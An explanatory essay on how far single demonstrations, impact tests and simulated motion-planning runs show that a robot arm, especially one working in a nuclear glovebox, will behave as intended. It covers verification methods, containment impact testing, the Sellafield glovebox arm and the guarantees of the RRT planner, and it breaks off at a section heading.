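# What physical and simulated demonstrations show about whether a robot will behave as intended

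## What is a demonstration, and what can one successful run prove?

A demonstration is a run of a system that someone stages to show that the system can do something. A robot's run may be physical, with a real arm moving real objects, or simulated, with software computing how the arm, its sensors and its surroundings would behave. The people watching usually want to know how the robot will behave later, with other objects, in other rooms and after months of use. A single run does not show this, because it samples only a very small part of the robot's operating conditions, which are the full range of places, objects, loads, lighting and wear in which the robot has to work.

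Engineers also distinguish a fault from a failure. A fault is a defect in the software, hardware or design, and a failure is the wrong behaviour it causes. A fault may not cause a failure until certain conditions occur, which can take years, so a robot with a serious fault can still complete a demonstration without failing.

A robot arm that moves wrongly in a nuclear glovebox could release radioactive or toxic material. A glovebox is a sealed cabinet in which workers handle such material from outside, using built-in gloves or a robot arm. Its walls and windows are the containment, the barrier that keeps the material inside. AWE (2019), the British nuclear weapons organisation, described one remotely controlled system with an arm that weighs 30 kg, lifts 14 kg and reaches 820 mm. Mulvana, Marsland and colleagues (2024), in *Implementing autonomy in nuclear robotics; an experience-informed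 review of applying SACE*, analysed the hazards that would arise if software guided the two arms of an existing glovebox. Cameras on the cabinet and at the end of the arm would find a radioactive sample, and the software would decide how to move it through cutting, cleaning and packaging. Such an arm also needs a motion planner, which is software that computes a collision-free path through a model of the surroundings. One hazard the team identified is that the arm, while carrying an object, continues along its path into its own mounting frame and breaches the containment.

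Simpler arms have already worked in radioactive gloveboxes. In a press release, *RrOBO* (2025), the engineering company AtkinsRéalis described how a team fitted a remotely controlled arm into two active gloveboxes at Sellafield, the British nuclear site, after months of design and off-site testing. The company wrote that the team had "proved" the robot could carry out a complex series of precise tasks with the containment intact, and that it can now go into other old gloveboxes on the site. Sellafield has hundreds of disused gloveboxes. Some are 60 years old, and they can still hold contaminated pipes, cables and sharp objects. The arm's performance in two gloveboxes is not enough by itself to show how well it would work in the others.

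### Four ways to check a requirement

To systems engineers, verification means checking whether a product meets its written requirements, and validation means checking whether it does what the customer needs where the customer will use it. A gripper that closes with the specified force passes verification, but it fails validation if the real samples are too slippery for that force to hold.

NASA's *Product Verification*, a chapter of the agency's Systems Engineering Handbook, gives four methods of verification:

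- Inspection is visual examination of the finished product. NASA's example is looking at a safety pin to see whether its red warning flag carries the right words.
- Analysis uses mathematical models to predict whether a design will do, generally before there is any hardware to try. NASA puts simulation here.
- Demonstration means using the product to show that it achieves a requirement. NASA calls it "a basic confirmation of performance capability".
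- Test means using the product under controlled conditions to obtain detailed data. NASA calls it the most resource-intensive of the four.

NASA distinguishes a demonstration from a test by "the lack of detailed data gathering". *System Verification*, an entry by Snoderly and Faisandier in a reference work for systems engineers, likewise says that a demonstration uses little or no instrumentation, and that it generally consists of trials the supplier has selected. Observers compare the result with an expected response, so a demonstration has some standard to meet, but it yields few numbers.

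In a demonstration, the glovebox arm picks up a pellet and drops it into a can while visitors watch. They learn that the pellet reached the can, but they would probably be equally satisfied whether the arm's elbow cleared the window by 2 mm or 200 mm. In a test, engineers write down beforehand how close the arm may come to the window, and instruments record how close it came.

What a demonstration shows also depends on who operates the system. NASA allows a demonstration to be a one-time event in which test pilots take an aircraft to its limits, which nobody would normally expect of an ordinary pilot. Developers who demonstrate their own robot with objects they know well are much like those test pilots.

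Simulated runs are harder to classify in this scheme, because NASA counts them as analysis, while Snoderly and Faisandier allow a test to take place under simulated conditions. The label matters less than the simulator's fidelity, meaning how closely it reproduces the robot, its sensors and its surroundings. In *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, Imrie and Stefanakos (2025) describe a University of York project that built an approximate glovebox workspace with an industrial arm and two 3D cameras, and copied the set-up in a simulator to train the arm. They write that the assurance evidence must cover how accurate the simulator's physics is and how similar the simulated set-up is to the physical one. Without that evidence, a good simulated run shows how the simulated arm behaves but not whether the physical arm will do the same.

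The usual reason for using simulation, given in the white paper *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), is that it offers a middle ground between physical testing and formal methods. Physical testing is realistic but hard to make exhaustive. Formal methods, which prove properties mathematically, are precise but may need an abstract model of the system.

### Three claims and one run

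People who say that a robot "works" may be claiming any of three things, some much stronger than others. Let *C* stand for the operating conditions and *c* for one fully specified case within them, such as this pellet in this spot, under this light, with this much wear on the gripper.

- The capability claim: there is at least one case *c* in *C* in which the robot behaves correctly. It can do X.
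- The reliability claim: in a case drawn at random from actual use, the robot behaves correctly with probability at least *p*. It does X in, say, 99% of cases.
- The universal claim: the robot behaves correctly in every case *c* in *C*. It always does X.

Suppose the robot succeeds once, in case *c*₀. The capability claim follows at once, since *c*₀ is the example it asks for. The universal claim does not follow, because the run leaves every other case in *C* untouched. The reliability claim gains only a little support. A robot that fails half the time will still look perfect in half of all single-run demonstrations. If the developers can choose which run to show, the position is worse: a robot that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of producing at least one good run in ten independent attempts. (How many runs a reliability claim does need is a statistical question, and the numbers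 are large.)

If the robot fails once, in case *c*₁, the universal claim is false, however many times the robot later succeeds. The capability claim still holds; it is the weakest of the claims and the only one that a single success can prove. The reliability claim may also hold, since a robot that is right 99% of the time is wrong in the other 1%.

A failed run refutes the universal claim only if the failed case lies inside *C*. Developers sometimes answer a failure by saying that the lighting or the object was never part of the intended use, which may be fair. But if they redraw *C* after each failure to exclude the failed case, no run can contradict the claim. Writing *C* down before the runs helps prevent this.

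The other condition is a sound oracle, the rule used to decide whether an observed run was correct. *Testing can be formal, too*, Gaudel's paper on the theory of program testing, describes how hard this decision often is, even for ordinary software with a formal specification. Checking that the pellet is in the can is simple, but checking that the arm put no dangerous load on the containment requires force measurements, which a demonstration typically lacks.

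A weak oracle can also miss what Hierons, writing on software testing, calls coincidental correctness, where a system produces the expected output for the wrong reason. The arm's software might have the wrong position for the mounting frame. If the pellet happens to lie on the far side of the cabinet, the arm never goes near the frame and the run looks perfect. The capability claim still holds, strictly speaking, but the spectators will probably believe they saw the arm avoid the frame.

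### Dijkstra's remark and its limits

The best-known statement of this asymmetry is by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence!" People usually quote the line alone, but in the original it is a corollary to an argument about a piece of hardware.

Dijkstra's university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Testing the circuit on all 2⁵⁴ pairs of numbers, about 18 quadrillion, would have taken more than 10,000 years, even though each multiplication took only tens of microseconds. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users needed all of them to be right because nobody could know in advance which few would come up. Testing only a sample could miss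 whole classes of critical cases.

Dijkstra concluded that we can trust a multiplier only by looking at how it works inside and reasoning from its structure. He argued that treating it as a black box, and observing only its inputs and outputs, cannot justify that trust.

Taken literally, Dijkstra's "never" is too strong. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives two exceptions, both of which Dijkstra's argument allows. If a function has only a few possible inputs, a programmer can prove it correct by trying them all. A passing test also shows that a function handles the tested input correctly.

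Neither exception helps much with a camera-guided robot. A grey-scale image of ten by ten pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 2⁸⁰⁰ forms, far too many to test, whereas the multiplier has 2⁵⁴ possible inputs. The guarantee for inputs already tried is also less useful than it is for a program, because a physical robot practically never meets the same input twice. Between runs, the light may shift, the pellet may lie a millimetre further to the left, or the gripper pads may wear a little.

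### The missing premise

People do generalise from single runs, and often they are right to. Nobody closes a door a thousand times before trusting the latch. What makes the inference work is an extra premise, which usually goes unspoken:

1. The robot behaved correctly in the case shown.
2. The new cases do not differ from the case shown in any way that matters to the outcome.
3. So the robot will behave correctly in the new cases.

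The argument is valid. Everything hangs on the second line, and the run itself is no evidence for it.

Gaudel states the same premise formally for software and calls it a uniformity hypothesis: if a program is correct on any one input in a set *D*, it is correct on every input in *D*. A tester who accepts this needs to try only one input from *D*. Gaudel shows that the more testers assume about a program, the fewer tests they need. A tester who assumes very little has to try everything, which is generally impossible, while one who assumes the program is correct needs no tests at all. A single demonstration is very close to the second case. Gaudel advises testers to present the hypotheses along with any set of tests, a standard that few robot demonstrations would meet.

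Even Gaudel's minimal hypothesis assumes a lot about a robot. It assumes, among other things, that no internal state of the program influences how its operations behave, so that they act like mathematical functions. She notes that this is far from a weak assumption for software. A robot's joints also warm up and its gears wear, so its arm is in a slightly different state on Friday than it was on Monday.

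Engineers have working rules for when the premise is good enough. Snoderly and Faisandier accept similarity as a verification technique if the new item resembles the old one in design, manufacture and use, the old one passed checks at least as stringent, and the new environment is identical to the old one or less demanding. The arm at Sellafield can easily meet the design condition, since the same system can go into the next cabinet, but the environment condition is harder to meet. As Mulvana and colleagues note, gloveboxes differ in design and material according to their tasks, and a cabinet full of old cables is more demanding than a clear one. A human operator can adapt to some of the differences, and AtkinsRéalis may well have good evidence that the arm suits particular cabinets. That evidence would have to come from surveys of those cabinets, because the two successful runs cannot provide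 it.

### A latch and an arm

How far the premise holds depends on the machine. In a spring-loaded cabinet latch, for example, the frame pushes a plunger back as the door closes, and the spring then drives the plunger into a slot, which keeps the door shut. An engineer who closes the door once and sees it hold may then ask whether it will hold tomorrow.

A well-tried spring will very probably work as intended. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft international standard, sets out when a spring counts as "well-tried". The maker must have chosen the material and treatment carefully, and the spring must have enough guidance to keep it in line and a sufficient safety margin against fatigue, which an endurance test can show. One accepted design for coil springs keeps the gaps between the turns narrower than the wire and leaves enough force to do the job even after the spring breaks. With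 well-tried springs and carefully chosen fastenings, designers may exclude fracture, wear and sticking of the spring from the faults they have to guard against.

That leaves a short list of differences that could matter, such as the weight of the door, the temperature, dirt and the number of closings. Most of them make the latch's job harder in only one direction, so an engineer can test the heaviest door and let the result stand for lighter ones. The premise is still only nearly true. ISO warns that "well-tried" status depends mainly on the application and does not rule out every fault, and a latch that lasts for decades in a dry cabinet may corrode in one that holds acid. Nearly all the confidence comes from knowing how latches work, as Dijkstra advised, and very little comes from the single closing of the door.

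In a demonstration with a camera-guided arm instead of the latch, the arm lifts a pellet, carries it past the mounting frame and sets it down in a can. For the next run to go as well, the pellet and the can must be in roughly the same positions. A reflection in the window, a scratch on it or a glove hanging in view may also matter, because each alters the image the software uses to work out where things are. The York team put up a makeshift glass wall beside its arm because glass can cause visual problems. Mulvana and colleagues looked for hazards by comparing the real state of the glovebox with the state the system has recorded, since a disparity can turn a sensible decision into a dangerous one. A good run shows at most that any disparity was harmless that time.

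There is also no equivalent of the heaviest door, because nobody can rank camera images from easy to hard and try only the hardest. A dim scene may cause no trouble while a brighter one produces a glare that hides the edge of the frame. Small differences can also have large effects. If the pellet is moved a centimetre, the motion planner may take the arm round the other side of the frame, through space that the demonstrated path never entered. If the controller is a learned policy, which developers obtain by machine learning instead of writing it by hand, they cannot readily work out which differences matter by reading the program. They therefore lack much of the basis the engineer had for trusting the latch.

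Safety standards for machinery reflect the same contrast. The ISO draft requires that the behaviour of a well-tried valve or pressure switch is well defined and can be completely determined under all conditions. Microprocessors and programmable controllers are not on the list of well-tried components. KAN's *DGUV Test position paper on the safety of control systems on machinery*, a notice from a German commission on workplace safety standards, reports that German testing and certification bodies want to keep them off the list. The notice concerns single-channel controls, those without redundancy or built-in testing, so it does not describe a general ban on electronics. Even so, an ordinary programmable controller is far simpler than software that interprets camera images.

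The difference is arguably one of degree, and engineers can bring the premise closer to the truth by fixing the lighting, standardising the objects and restricting where the arm may go. A glovebox suits this approach because it is small and sealed. Mulvana and colleagues found that using one reduced the number of environmental conditions they had to consider, and that in many cases a pre-programmed routine could easily replace an autonomous decision. However, they cautioned that such close control over surroundings and objects might not carry over to a real deployment. The method they followed also gave no guidance on how to confirm that they had thought of every relevant condition, so they relied on peer review. This second problem seems more serious, because the premise also covers differences that nobody thought to list.

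In the nuclear industry, an operator would argue for the premise in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that British licensing rules require the operator of a nuclear site to produce an adequate safety case that demonstrates the safety of its operations and identifies the conditions and limits they need. Some of those limits do not depend on predicting what the arm will do. For example, engineers can use an impact test to measure how hard a blow the glovebox window can take.

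## What does an impact test on a containment show?

An arm inside a glovebox can break the containment by hitting it, leaning on it, or driving a tool or a piece of waste through it. The windows are a weak point. Tokatli, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Robot-Assisted Glovebox Teleoperation for Nuclear Industry*, write that the glass often contains lead to block radiation, and that radiation commonly turns it yellow and brittle over the years. Some of it also crazes, or develops a spread of fine cracks, which weakens the containment further. The arm may also strike the metal hull or a glove port. Even when it touches neither, the arm loads its mounting frame whenever it pushes on an object, because the frame must resist an equal force in the opposite direction.

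Glovebox windows can break even when no robot is involved. *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending November 17, 2023* (Gutowski, 2023) describes how a worker at the laboratory's plutonium facility lost control of an empty container while trying to open it in a glovebox. The container hit the window, cracked the inner pane of laminated safety glass and shattered the outer leaded layer.

For AWE's glovebox robot, *Robotics Safety Philosophy* (Wallwork and Ross, 2019) estimates that a release of breathable material would give a worker standing at the cabinet a radiation dose of 20 to 350 millisieverts (mSv) if no safeguard worked. British law normally limits a radiation worker to 20 mSv a year.

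### How engineers carry out the test

In an impact test, engineers swing or fire a striker of known mass into a panel at a known speed, then compare the damage with a criterion they wrote down beforehand. Much of the published work concerns machine guards, the fences and screens that separate factory workers from moving machinery. ISO 14120 (ISO, 2015), the international standard for these guards, requires them to withstand foreseeable impacts from machinery "as far as practicable". The standard is still current, though it has been under periodic review since January 2026. Its annexes give two example methods, one with a projectile and one with a pendulum. Both annexes are "informative", so manufacturers may use other methods.

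*Smart Fix 1600 Joules* (2017), published by the Swedish guard maker Troax, reports a pendulum test on a wall of polycarbonate panels 3 mm thick. Engineers raised a 100 kg weight by 1.63 m and let it swing into the wall from the side where the machine would stand. It struck two-thirds of the way up with an energy of about 1,600 joules. The middle panel and the posts stayed bent, but the weight did not go through and no parts came off. Troax concluded that the wall had performed well.

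A fence panel that bends still keeps a robot away from people, but the same result could count as a failure on a glovebox, where a bent window may pull away from its seal and let radioactive dust escape. An impact test on a containment therefore needs a stricter criterion, such as passing a leak test after the blow. Leak testing is already part of glovebox maintenance, according to Tokatli and colleagues.

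The energy of the blow is also a choice. *How strong must guard fencing be?*, by another guard maker, Axelent, explains that ISO 14120 sets no minimum energy for impacts from inside the fence, so the machine's designer has to work it out from the mass and speed of whatever might hit the fence. For impacts from outside, the standard sets a minimum of 115 J, the energy of a soft 90 kg body moving at 1.6 m/s, which represents a person walking into the fence. A maker's report that a guard "passed the pendulum test" is therefore not very informative unless it also gives the energy of the blow and the side that was hit.

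Engineers also vary the striker's shape and material. Mewes and Trapp (2000), in *Impact Resistance of Materials for Guards on Cutting Machine Tools*, fired steel cylinders at guard materials and found that 8 mm of polycarbonate resisted them about as well as 3 mm of sheet steel. For guards on grinding machines, Mewes, Mewes and Herbst (2011) used ceramic projectiles with shapes that included flat faces, wedges and pyramids. They then burst real grinding wheels inside guards of the same materials to check that the projectiles were a fair substitute. A glovebox designer could similarly drive a real robot arm into a spare panel after the pendulum tests.

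Collaborative robots work beside people without a fence, so impact tests on them measure how hard the arm hits rather than how much force a barrier can withstand. In *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020) drove two arms straight down onto a force sensor, more than 400 times each. A spring and a damping pad made the sensor behave roughly like the back of a hand. The team varied the distance from the robot's base, the height, and the speed (from 0.20 to 0.40 m/s). When they repeated a blow three times with one arm, a UR10e, the standard deviation was never more than 4 newtons (N). Blows are thus far more repeatable than camera images, which is much of the reason for testing them.

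The team compared their measurements with ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. For the hand, the limit is 140 N if the robot clamps it against something and 280 N if the hand can move away. In 2025 ISO moved the specification's content into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot applications. The contents list in BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the British edition, puts the contact limits in one informative annex and the methods for checking them in another. Matthias Umbreit, a member of the ISO robotics committee, explains in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that the pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and the force limits for broad surfaces. On 7 September 2026 the European Union listed the standard as harmonised, so manufacturers who follow it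 are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers.

None of this certifies a glovebox, because ISO 10218-2 excludes the hazards of use in nuclear environments and of handling radiating materials (ISO, 2025), and ISO 14120 is about protecting people from mechanical hazards. Designers can borrow the test methods but must set the impact severity and the pass criterion themselves.

### Energy, force and pressure

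A mass *m* moving at speed *v* has kinetic energy ½*mv*². A 10 kg mass has 5 J at 1 m/s and 20 J at 2 m/s, so doubling the speed quadruples the energy. ISO/TS 15066 estimates an arm's effective mass as the load plus half the mass of the arm's moving parts. If all 30 kg of AWE's arm counts as moving, its effective mass is 15 kg empty and 29 kg with its full 14 kg load, and its energy at 1 m/s rises from 7.5 J to 14.5 J.

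Gravity can supply more energy than the motors do. If the gripper drops a 14 kg load from half a metre above the glovebox floor, the load lands with about 69 J of kinetic energy.

| Blow | Energy |
|---|---|
| Robot striking a hand at the 280 N limit | 0.5 J |
| 10 kg at 1 m/s | 5 J |
| 10 kg at 2 m/s | 20 J |
| 14 kg load falling half a metre | 69 J |
| Person walking into a machine guard | 115 J |
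| Pendulum on the polycarbonate wall | 1,600 J |

The impact energy of a small robot arm is closer to the energies used in standard hammer tests for equipment than to those guard makers advertise. iTeh Standards' *Environmental testing* lists hammer tests from 0.14 J to 50 J.

The force on the panel depends on both the arm's energy and how far the panel gives. If the panel acts as a spring of stiffness *k*, the arm stops when the panel has absorbed all of the arm's energy, and the peak force is *F* = *v*√(*mk*). *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes how ISO/TS 15066 uses the same spring model to convert a force limit for a body part into an energy limit. With the specification's stiffness for a hand, 75,000 N/m, a 10 kg mass moving at 1 m/s produces a peak force of about 870 N. The same impact on a panel four times as stiff would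 produce twice the force.

The force of a steady push, by contrast, is greater closer to the joint. A joint that can exert a torque of 50 N m presses with 100 N at a point 0.5 m away and with 200 N at 0.25 m. For a given joint speed, however, the point at 0.5 m moves twice as fast. An arm therefore tends to strike hardest when stretched and pushes hardest when folded, so testing one pose does not cover the other.

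The pose in which an arm hits hardest also depends on how the controller limits speed. Some safety settings cap the speed of the tool instead of the joints. Svarny and colleagues found that at a fixed tool speed, the arms hit harder close to the base and low down, because their effective mass changes with the pose. At 0.25 m/s, the formula they fitted for the UR10e gives about 460 N at the nearest and lowest point they measured, and about 180 N at the farthest and highest. The formula in ISO/TS 15066, which uses one fixed mass for the whole arm, gives about 265 N at both points. An engineer who relied on the ISO formula would set the test load too low around the first point and unnecessarily high around the second.

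The contact area also matters. A force of 100 N spread over a pad of 10 cm² produces a pressure of 0.1 megapascals (MPa). The same force on a tool tip of 1 mm² produces 100 MPa, a thousand times as much. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of the contact limits, states that the force a robot may safely apply to a person is the pressure limit multiplied by the contact area. That area changes with the tool and the robot's pose.

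Finally, a robot arm has motors and may keep pushing after the initial blow, whereas a pendulum hits once and swings back. Svarny and colleagues distinguish the initial impact from a second phase, in which the force either dies away or persists because the robot has clamped something. In their trials, the UR10e never clamped anything, which is reassuring about one arm with one set of controller settings. An arm whose controller has failed might still keep pressing, so a test on a containment should include a sustained push as well as a blow.

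### One panel and one blow

When a panel passes an impact test, the result shows that that panel, in that frame, survived that blow. It does not show whether the robot's arm will avoid the panel, since engineers can run a pendulum test without a robot. It also does not directly show that another panel would survive, or that the same panel would survive a second blow.

Engineers who test machine guards have studied how reliable the results from a few shots are. In bisection, a common procedure, they fire faster after a panel holds and more slowly after one breaks, until they have narrowed down the speed at which panels fail. Uhlmann, Hörl and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluation of Testing Uncertainties for the Impact Resistance of Machine Guards* that bisection is inaccurate with few shots and gives no measure of its uncertainty. The alternative is to fire at several speeds, fit a curve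 to the results and estimate the speed at which the projectile would just get through, with a confidence interval. In trials with a 2.5 kg projectile on polycarbonate sheets, the calculated limit agreed well with the experiments. However, the method is for ductile materials, which deform before they break. The leaded glass in an old glovebox has become brittle, so its strength probably depends heavily on cracks that differ between windows.

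Ageing is a particular problem because laboratories normally test new panels. ISO 14120 requires guards to work throughout the foreseeable life of the machine or to have replaceable parts, and it lists temperature, light, oxygen and chemicals as examples of what degrades them. Glovebox windows are also exposed to decades of radiation. Testing an installed window to destruction would breach the containment, so engineers would need to test windows of similar age and exposure from retired gloveboxes, or replace the glass on a schedule before it weakens too far.

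Repeated blows need their own test because the first may leave an invisible crack that the second may open. In the standard hammer tests, the stated severity includes the number and location of the blows as well as their energy. An arm with a faulty position sensor could easily hit the same spot on every cycle, perhaps near the seal at the edge of a panel, and a single blow to the middle of the panel would not represent that.

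### A test that does not depend on the software

Despite these limits, an impact test can tell us something about a robot if it is severe enough to make the robot's decisions irrelevant. A bounding test is at least as severe as anything the system could do, so passing it covers all the milder cases. Suppose that no command, correct or faulty, can make the arm load the containment beyond some limit, and that the containment withstands that limit everywhere the arm can reach. Then the arm cannot break the containment, whatever its software does.

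An impact test can show that a containment will hold whatever the robot arm inside it does, which no number of successful pick-and-place runs can establish. This is possible because engineers can rank loads by severity, which they cannot do with camera images. They do not need to know how the arm interprets a reflection in the window if its worst possible response would leave the glass intact.

British regulators and nuclear companies reached much the same idea in 2023 in a regulatory sandbox, a trial in which companies and regulators explore how a new technology could win approval. The two regulators, ONR and the Environment Agency, describe the trial in *Regulators’ Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*. One of its two cases was a robotic glovebox for highly radioactive material. In one version, a person steered the arms while an AI system pushed back through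 the controls to prevent collisions. In the other, the system worked on its own under remote supervision. At an early workshop, participants listed how the glovebox's strength compared with the arms' maximum force as a key piece of evidence.

They then considered what would justify the autonomous version. The key engineering change they identified was replacing a glovebox design with a containment built to withstand "all postulated fault forces from the robotic arm". They also discussed using a weaker arm, or a layout in which the arm could not hit the containment. This fits their wider advice to assume that the AI component fails wherever the consequences could be serious. ONR and the Environment Agency stress that these are findings from two examples and not formal regulatory positions.

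The containment only has to withstand the postulated forces, which are the ones somebody thought of. Calculating them starts with what limits the arm. A motor that physically cannot exceed a certain torque gives a firm bound, but a torque limit in the controller is weaker because the controller might fail. Collision sensors can fail too. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) reports that a UR10e fitted with a touch-sensitive skin could move at 0.45 m/s within the force limits, compared with the 0.13 m/s that ISO/TS 15066 prescribes where clamping is possible, but only when the skin triggered the emergency stop. A designer who used the higher speed to calculate the worst blow would be relying on the skin, its wiring and the brakes all working.

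Wallwork and Ross listed controls for AWE's arm, from mechanical hard stops to software limits on the joints. They treated all of the robot's own safety systems as defence in depth, meaning extra layers of protection. Their main control was to keep people out of the room while the arm was working. That protects the workers even if the window breaks, but it does not stop the material from contaminating the room.

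Tools and loads can also invalidate the bound. The sandbox participants assumed that the arms might be holding tools. A screwdriver concentrates force on a small point, and a powered cutter can get through a panel with very little force, so a test that bounds only force and energy does not cover it. A heavier load than planned raises the energy of every blow. To keep the bound valid, operators have to control what goes into the glovebox for as long as the arm is in use, test again if they introduce a sharper tool or a stronger arm, and allow for the windows ageing.

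Even a perfect bound covers only one kind of harm. The arm could drop a sample, cut it in the wrong place or put it in the wrong waste container, all without touching a wall. The sandbox participants also asked whether a robot might be strong enough to change the form of the material and risk criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction. Wallwork and Ross put the unmitigated dose from criticality at 11.3 million mSv for a worker at the cabinet, by far the largest figure on their list, and at about 100 mSv even for a remote operator. Criticality does not require a broken window, so preventing it depends on what the arm does with the material, and therefore on the software.

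### The arm at Sellafield

This reasoning applies to the announcement about the robot that AtkinsRéalis and its partners put into two active gloveboxes at Sellafield in 2025. Sellafield Ltd, which runs the site, had already shown in 2023 that a different arm, inside a containment sleeve, could go into an existing glovebox, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Robotic arm passes glovebox test at Sellafield*.

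The 2025 project was one of Sellafield Ltd's Active Demonstrators, in which the company picks a clean-up problem and works with suppliers to design, test, install and demonstrate a solution. The team took the system to the site's MOX Active Demonstration Facility, where engineers operated the arm remotely with support and feedback from glovebox operators. The claim that the containment had stayed intact comes from a news story published on GOV.UK, the British government's website, on 22 July 2025. In the same story, Sellafield Ltd's innovation lead said the project had demonstrated "the viability of robotic glovebox operations" and had finished early and under budget.

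The published account supports the claim that an arm can enter an old, contaminated glovebox and do precise work under human control, and that the containment held in these two cases. That is an achievement, since fitting equipment into an active glovebox can itself cause a leak. But the GOV.UK story does not give the number of runs, any measured forces, the arm's speeds or how the team checked the containment. World Nuclear News' *Robotic arm retrofitted to old glovebox at Sellafield* repeats the same claims without adding test data. A reader cannot tell whether the arm ever touched a window, or whether the window would have survived if it had.

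More evidence probably exists. The site's operator needs a safety case for its work, and the months of off-site testing may well have covered forces and impacts. If those tests established the most damage the arm could do to the weakest window on the site, the announcement that it "can now be deployed on other legacy gloveboxes" would have much more support than two successful runs. Without such tests, it is unclear whether an older or more damaged window would survive an impact from the arm.

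The sleeve would also need testing, because a strong window does not protect against a tear in it. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026), in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*, show the Sellafield arm reaching through an ordinary glove port inside a sleeve, which keeps contamination off the robot and helps to maintain the containment. They warn that an arm that grasps a sharp object wrongly could tear its protective layer and might even breach the overall containment.

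Because engineers steered the arm, these runs also provide no evidence about how a motion planner would have guided it around the same clutter.

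## What does a simulated motion-planning run show?

When nobody steers a robot arm, software called a motion planner chooses its path. Developers usually try the planner in simulation first. They load a model of the cabinet, set a start and a goal, and watch a simulated arm move between them without touching anything.

### From joint angles to a path

A motion planner represents the whole pose of the arm as a single point. If an arm moves in a plane and has only a shoulder and an elbow, two angles fix its pose, so each pose corresponds to one point in a square, with the shoulder angle along one side and the elbow angle along the other. Engineers call this square the arm's configuration space. A post near the arm becomes a patch in the square, made up of every pair of angles at which some part of the arm would touch the post. The planner searches for a path from the start point to the goal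 point that avoids all such patches.

An arm with seven joints has a configuration space of seven dimensions. The arm that Japanese engineers are using inside a wrecked reactor at Fukushima Daiichi is 22 m long and has 18 axes, according to IRID (2026), the research institute that developed it, so its space has 18 dimensions. Mapping all the forbidden regions of such a space would take far too long, but a planner can check one pose at a time. It uses the joint angles to calculate where each part of the arm would be, then checks whether any part overlaps an obstacle in the geometric model.

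Sampling planners build a path out of many such checks. One of the most widely used is the rapidly-exploring random tree, or RRT. Kleinbort, Solovey and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic completeness of RRT for geometric and kinodynamic planning with forward propagation*, set out how it works. The tree begins as a single point, the start pose, and the planner repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random point in the configuration space.
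2. Find the point in the tree that is closest to it.
3. Go from there straight towards the random point, but no further than a fixed step length, and mark a new point.
4. Check the line to the new point for collisions. If there are none, add the point to the tree.

The tree spreads quickly into unexplored space because most of the random points fall there at first. Once a branch reaches the goal, the planner traces it back to the start to get the path.

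### What probabilistic completeness guarantees

RRT's main guarantee is probabilistic completeness, which means that if a path exists, the chance that the planner finds one tends to 1 as the number of samples grows. Kleinbort and colleagues proved this for problems where at least one path has some clearance, meaning that every pose within a distance *δ* of the path is also free of collisions. This distance is measured in the configuration space, so it is not the gap in millimetres between the arm and the window. The chance that RRT has not reached the goal after *k* rounds is then at most *ae*⁻ᵇᵏ, where *a* and *b* are positive constants that depend on the problem.

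The proof places a chain of small overlapping balls along the path that has clearance. If the tree has a point in one ball and the next random point lands in the following ball, the new line is certain to avoid collisions and the tree advances by one ball. The probability *p* of such a hit is the ball's share of the whole space. RRT needs at most *m* hits to reach the goal, one for each step in the chain, and the chance of getting fewer than *m* shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

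A probability that tends to 1 can take a very large number of rounds to get close to it. Suppose an arm has seven joints, each joint's range counts as one unit, and the path is one unit long with a clearance of 0.1. The proof then uses 50 steps and balls of radius 0.02, which makes *p* about 6 in a trillion, so 50 hits would take about 8 trillion rounds on average. Real planners are usually much faster because the tree can reach the goal by many routes that the proof ignores, but we know this from experience, not from the theorem. Halving the clearance makes each hit 128 times less likely, which helps to explain why narrow gaps are hard for this kind of planner.

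The guarantee does not cover path quality. RRT provably does not converge on the best path, and it may return one that wanders or runs close to an obstacle. RRT also cannot establish that a task is impossible, because when no path exists it keeps sampling until someone stops it. Small changes to the algorithm can also break the guarantee. Kleinbort and colleagues note that one variant in the original RRT paper later turned out not to be probabilistically complete.

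Two further assumptions in the proof matter more for safety. One is that the collision check in step 4 catches every collision, and the other is that the obstacles in the model match those in the room.

### What a successful run establishes

A successful run shows that a path exists in the model between the given start and goal, and that the planner found it with the random seed used, which is the number that sets the sequence of random points. This evidence of what the planner can do in the model helps engineers decide where to mount an arm or whether it can reach the back of a cabinet, because one path is enough to answer the question.

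Watching the simulated arm follow the path adds less than it seems to. If the simulator loads the same geometric model as the planner, the replay mostly repeats the planner's own collision check, and any error in the model passes both times. Much of what could go wrong on the real robot plays no part in such a run:

- Perception: the planner reads the position of every object from a file, whereas a real robot has to get it from cameras or scanners with noise and blind spots.
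- Calibration: in the model, the arm's base, joint sensors and cameras line up perfectly.
- Tracking: the simulated arm may simply jump from pose to pose, while a real controller has to drive motors that lag and overshoot.
- Flexing: long, thin arms sag under their own weight and vibrate when they move. UKAEA's *LongOps Project Report* (2025), on a British-Japanese project for nuclear clean-up, states that common commercial physics software cannot simulate this, so the team built its own.
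- Cables: they can snag, pull or break, and planners often leave them out of the model.
- A changed scene: someone may have moved an object since the last survey.
- Timing: the joints have to move in step. If one stalls while the others turn, the arm leaves the planned path even if it later arrives at the right pose.

Tests of the Fukushima arm on a mock-up revealed several of these. IRID's *Development of Technology for Detailed Investigation inside Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* (2025) reports that a bug in the original control system sometimes left one joint still when three should have been moving. Engineers also redesigned parts of a smaller two-armed manipulator, which services the main arm, to stop the power cables for its cameras and tools from failing. A simulator that computes motor torques and bending can test for some of the items on the list, to the extent that its physics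 is accurate.

### A bar between two poses

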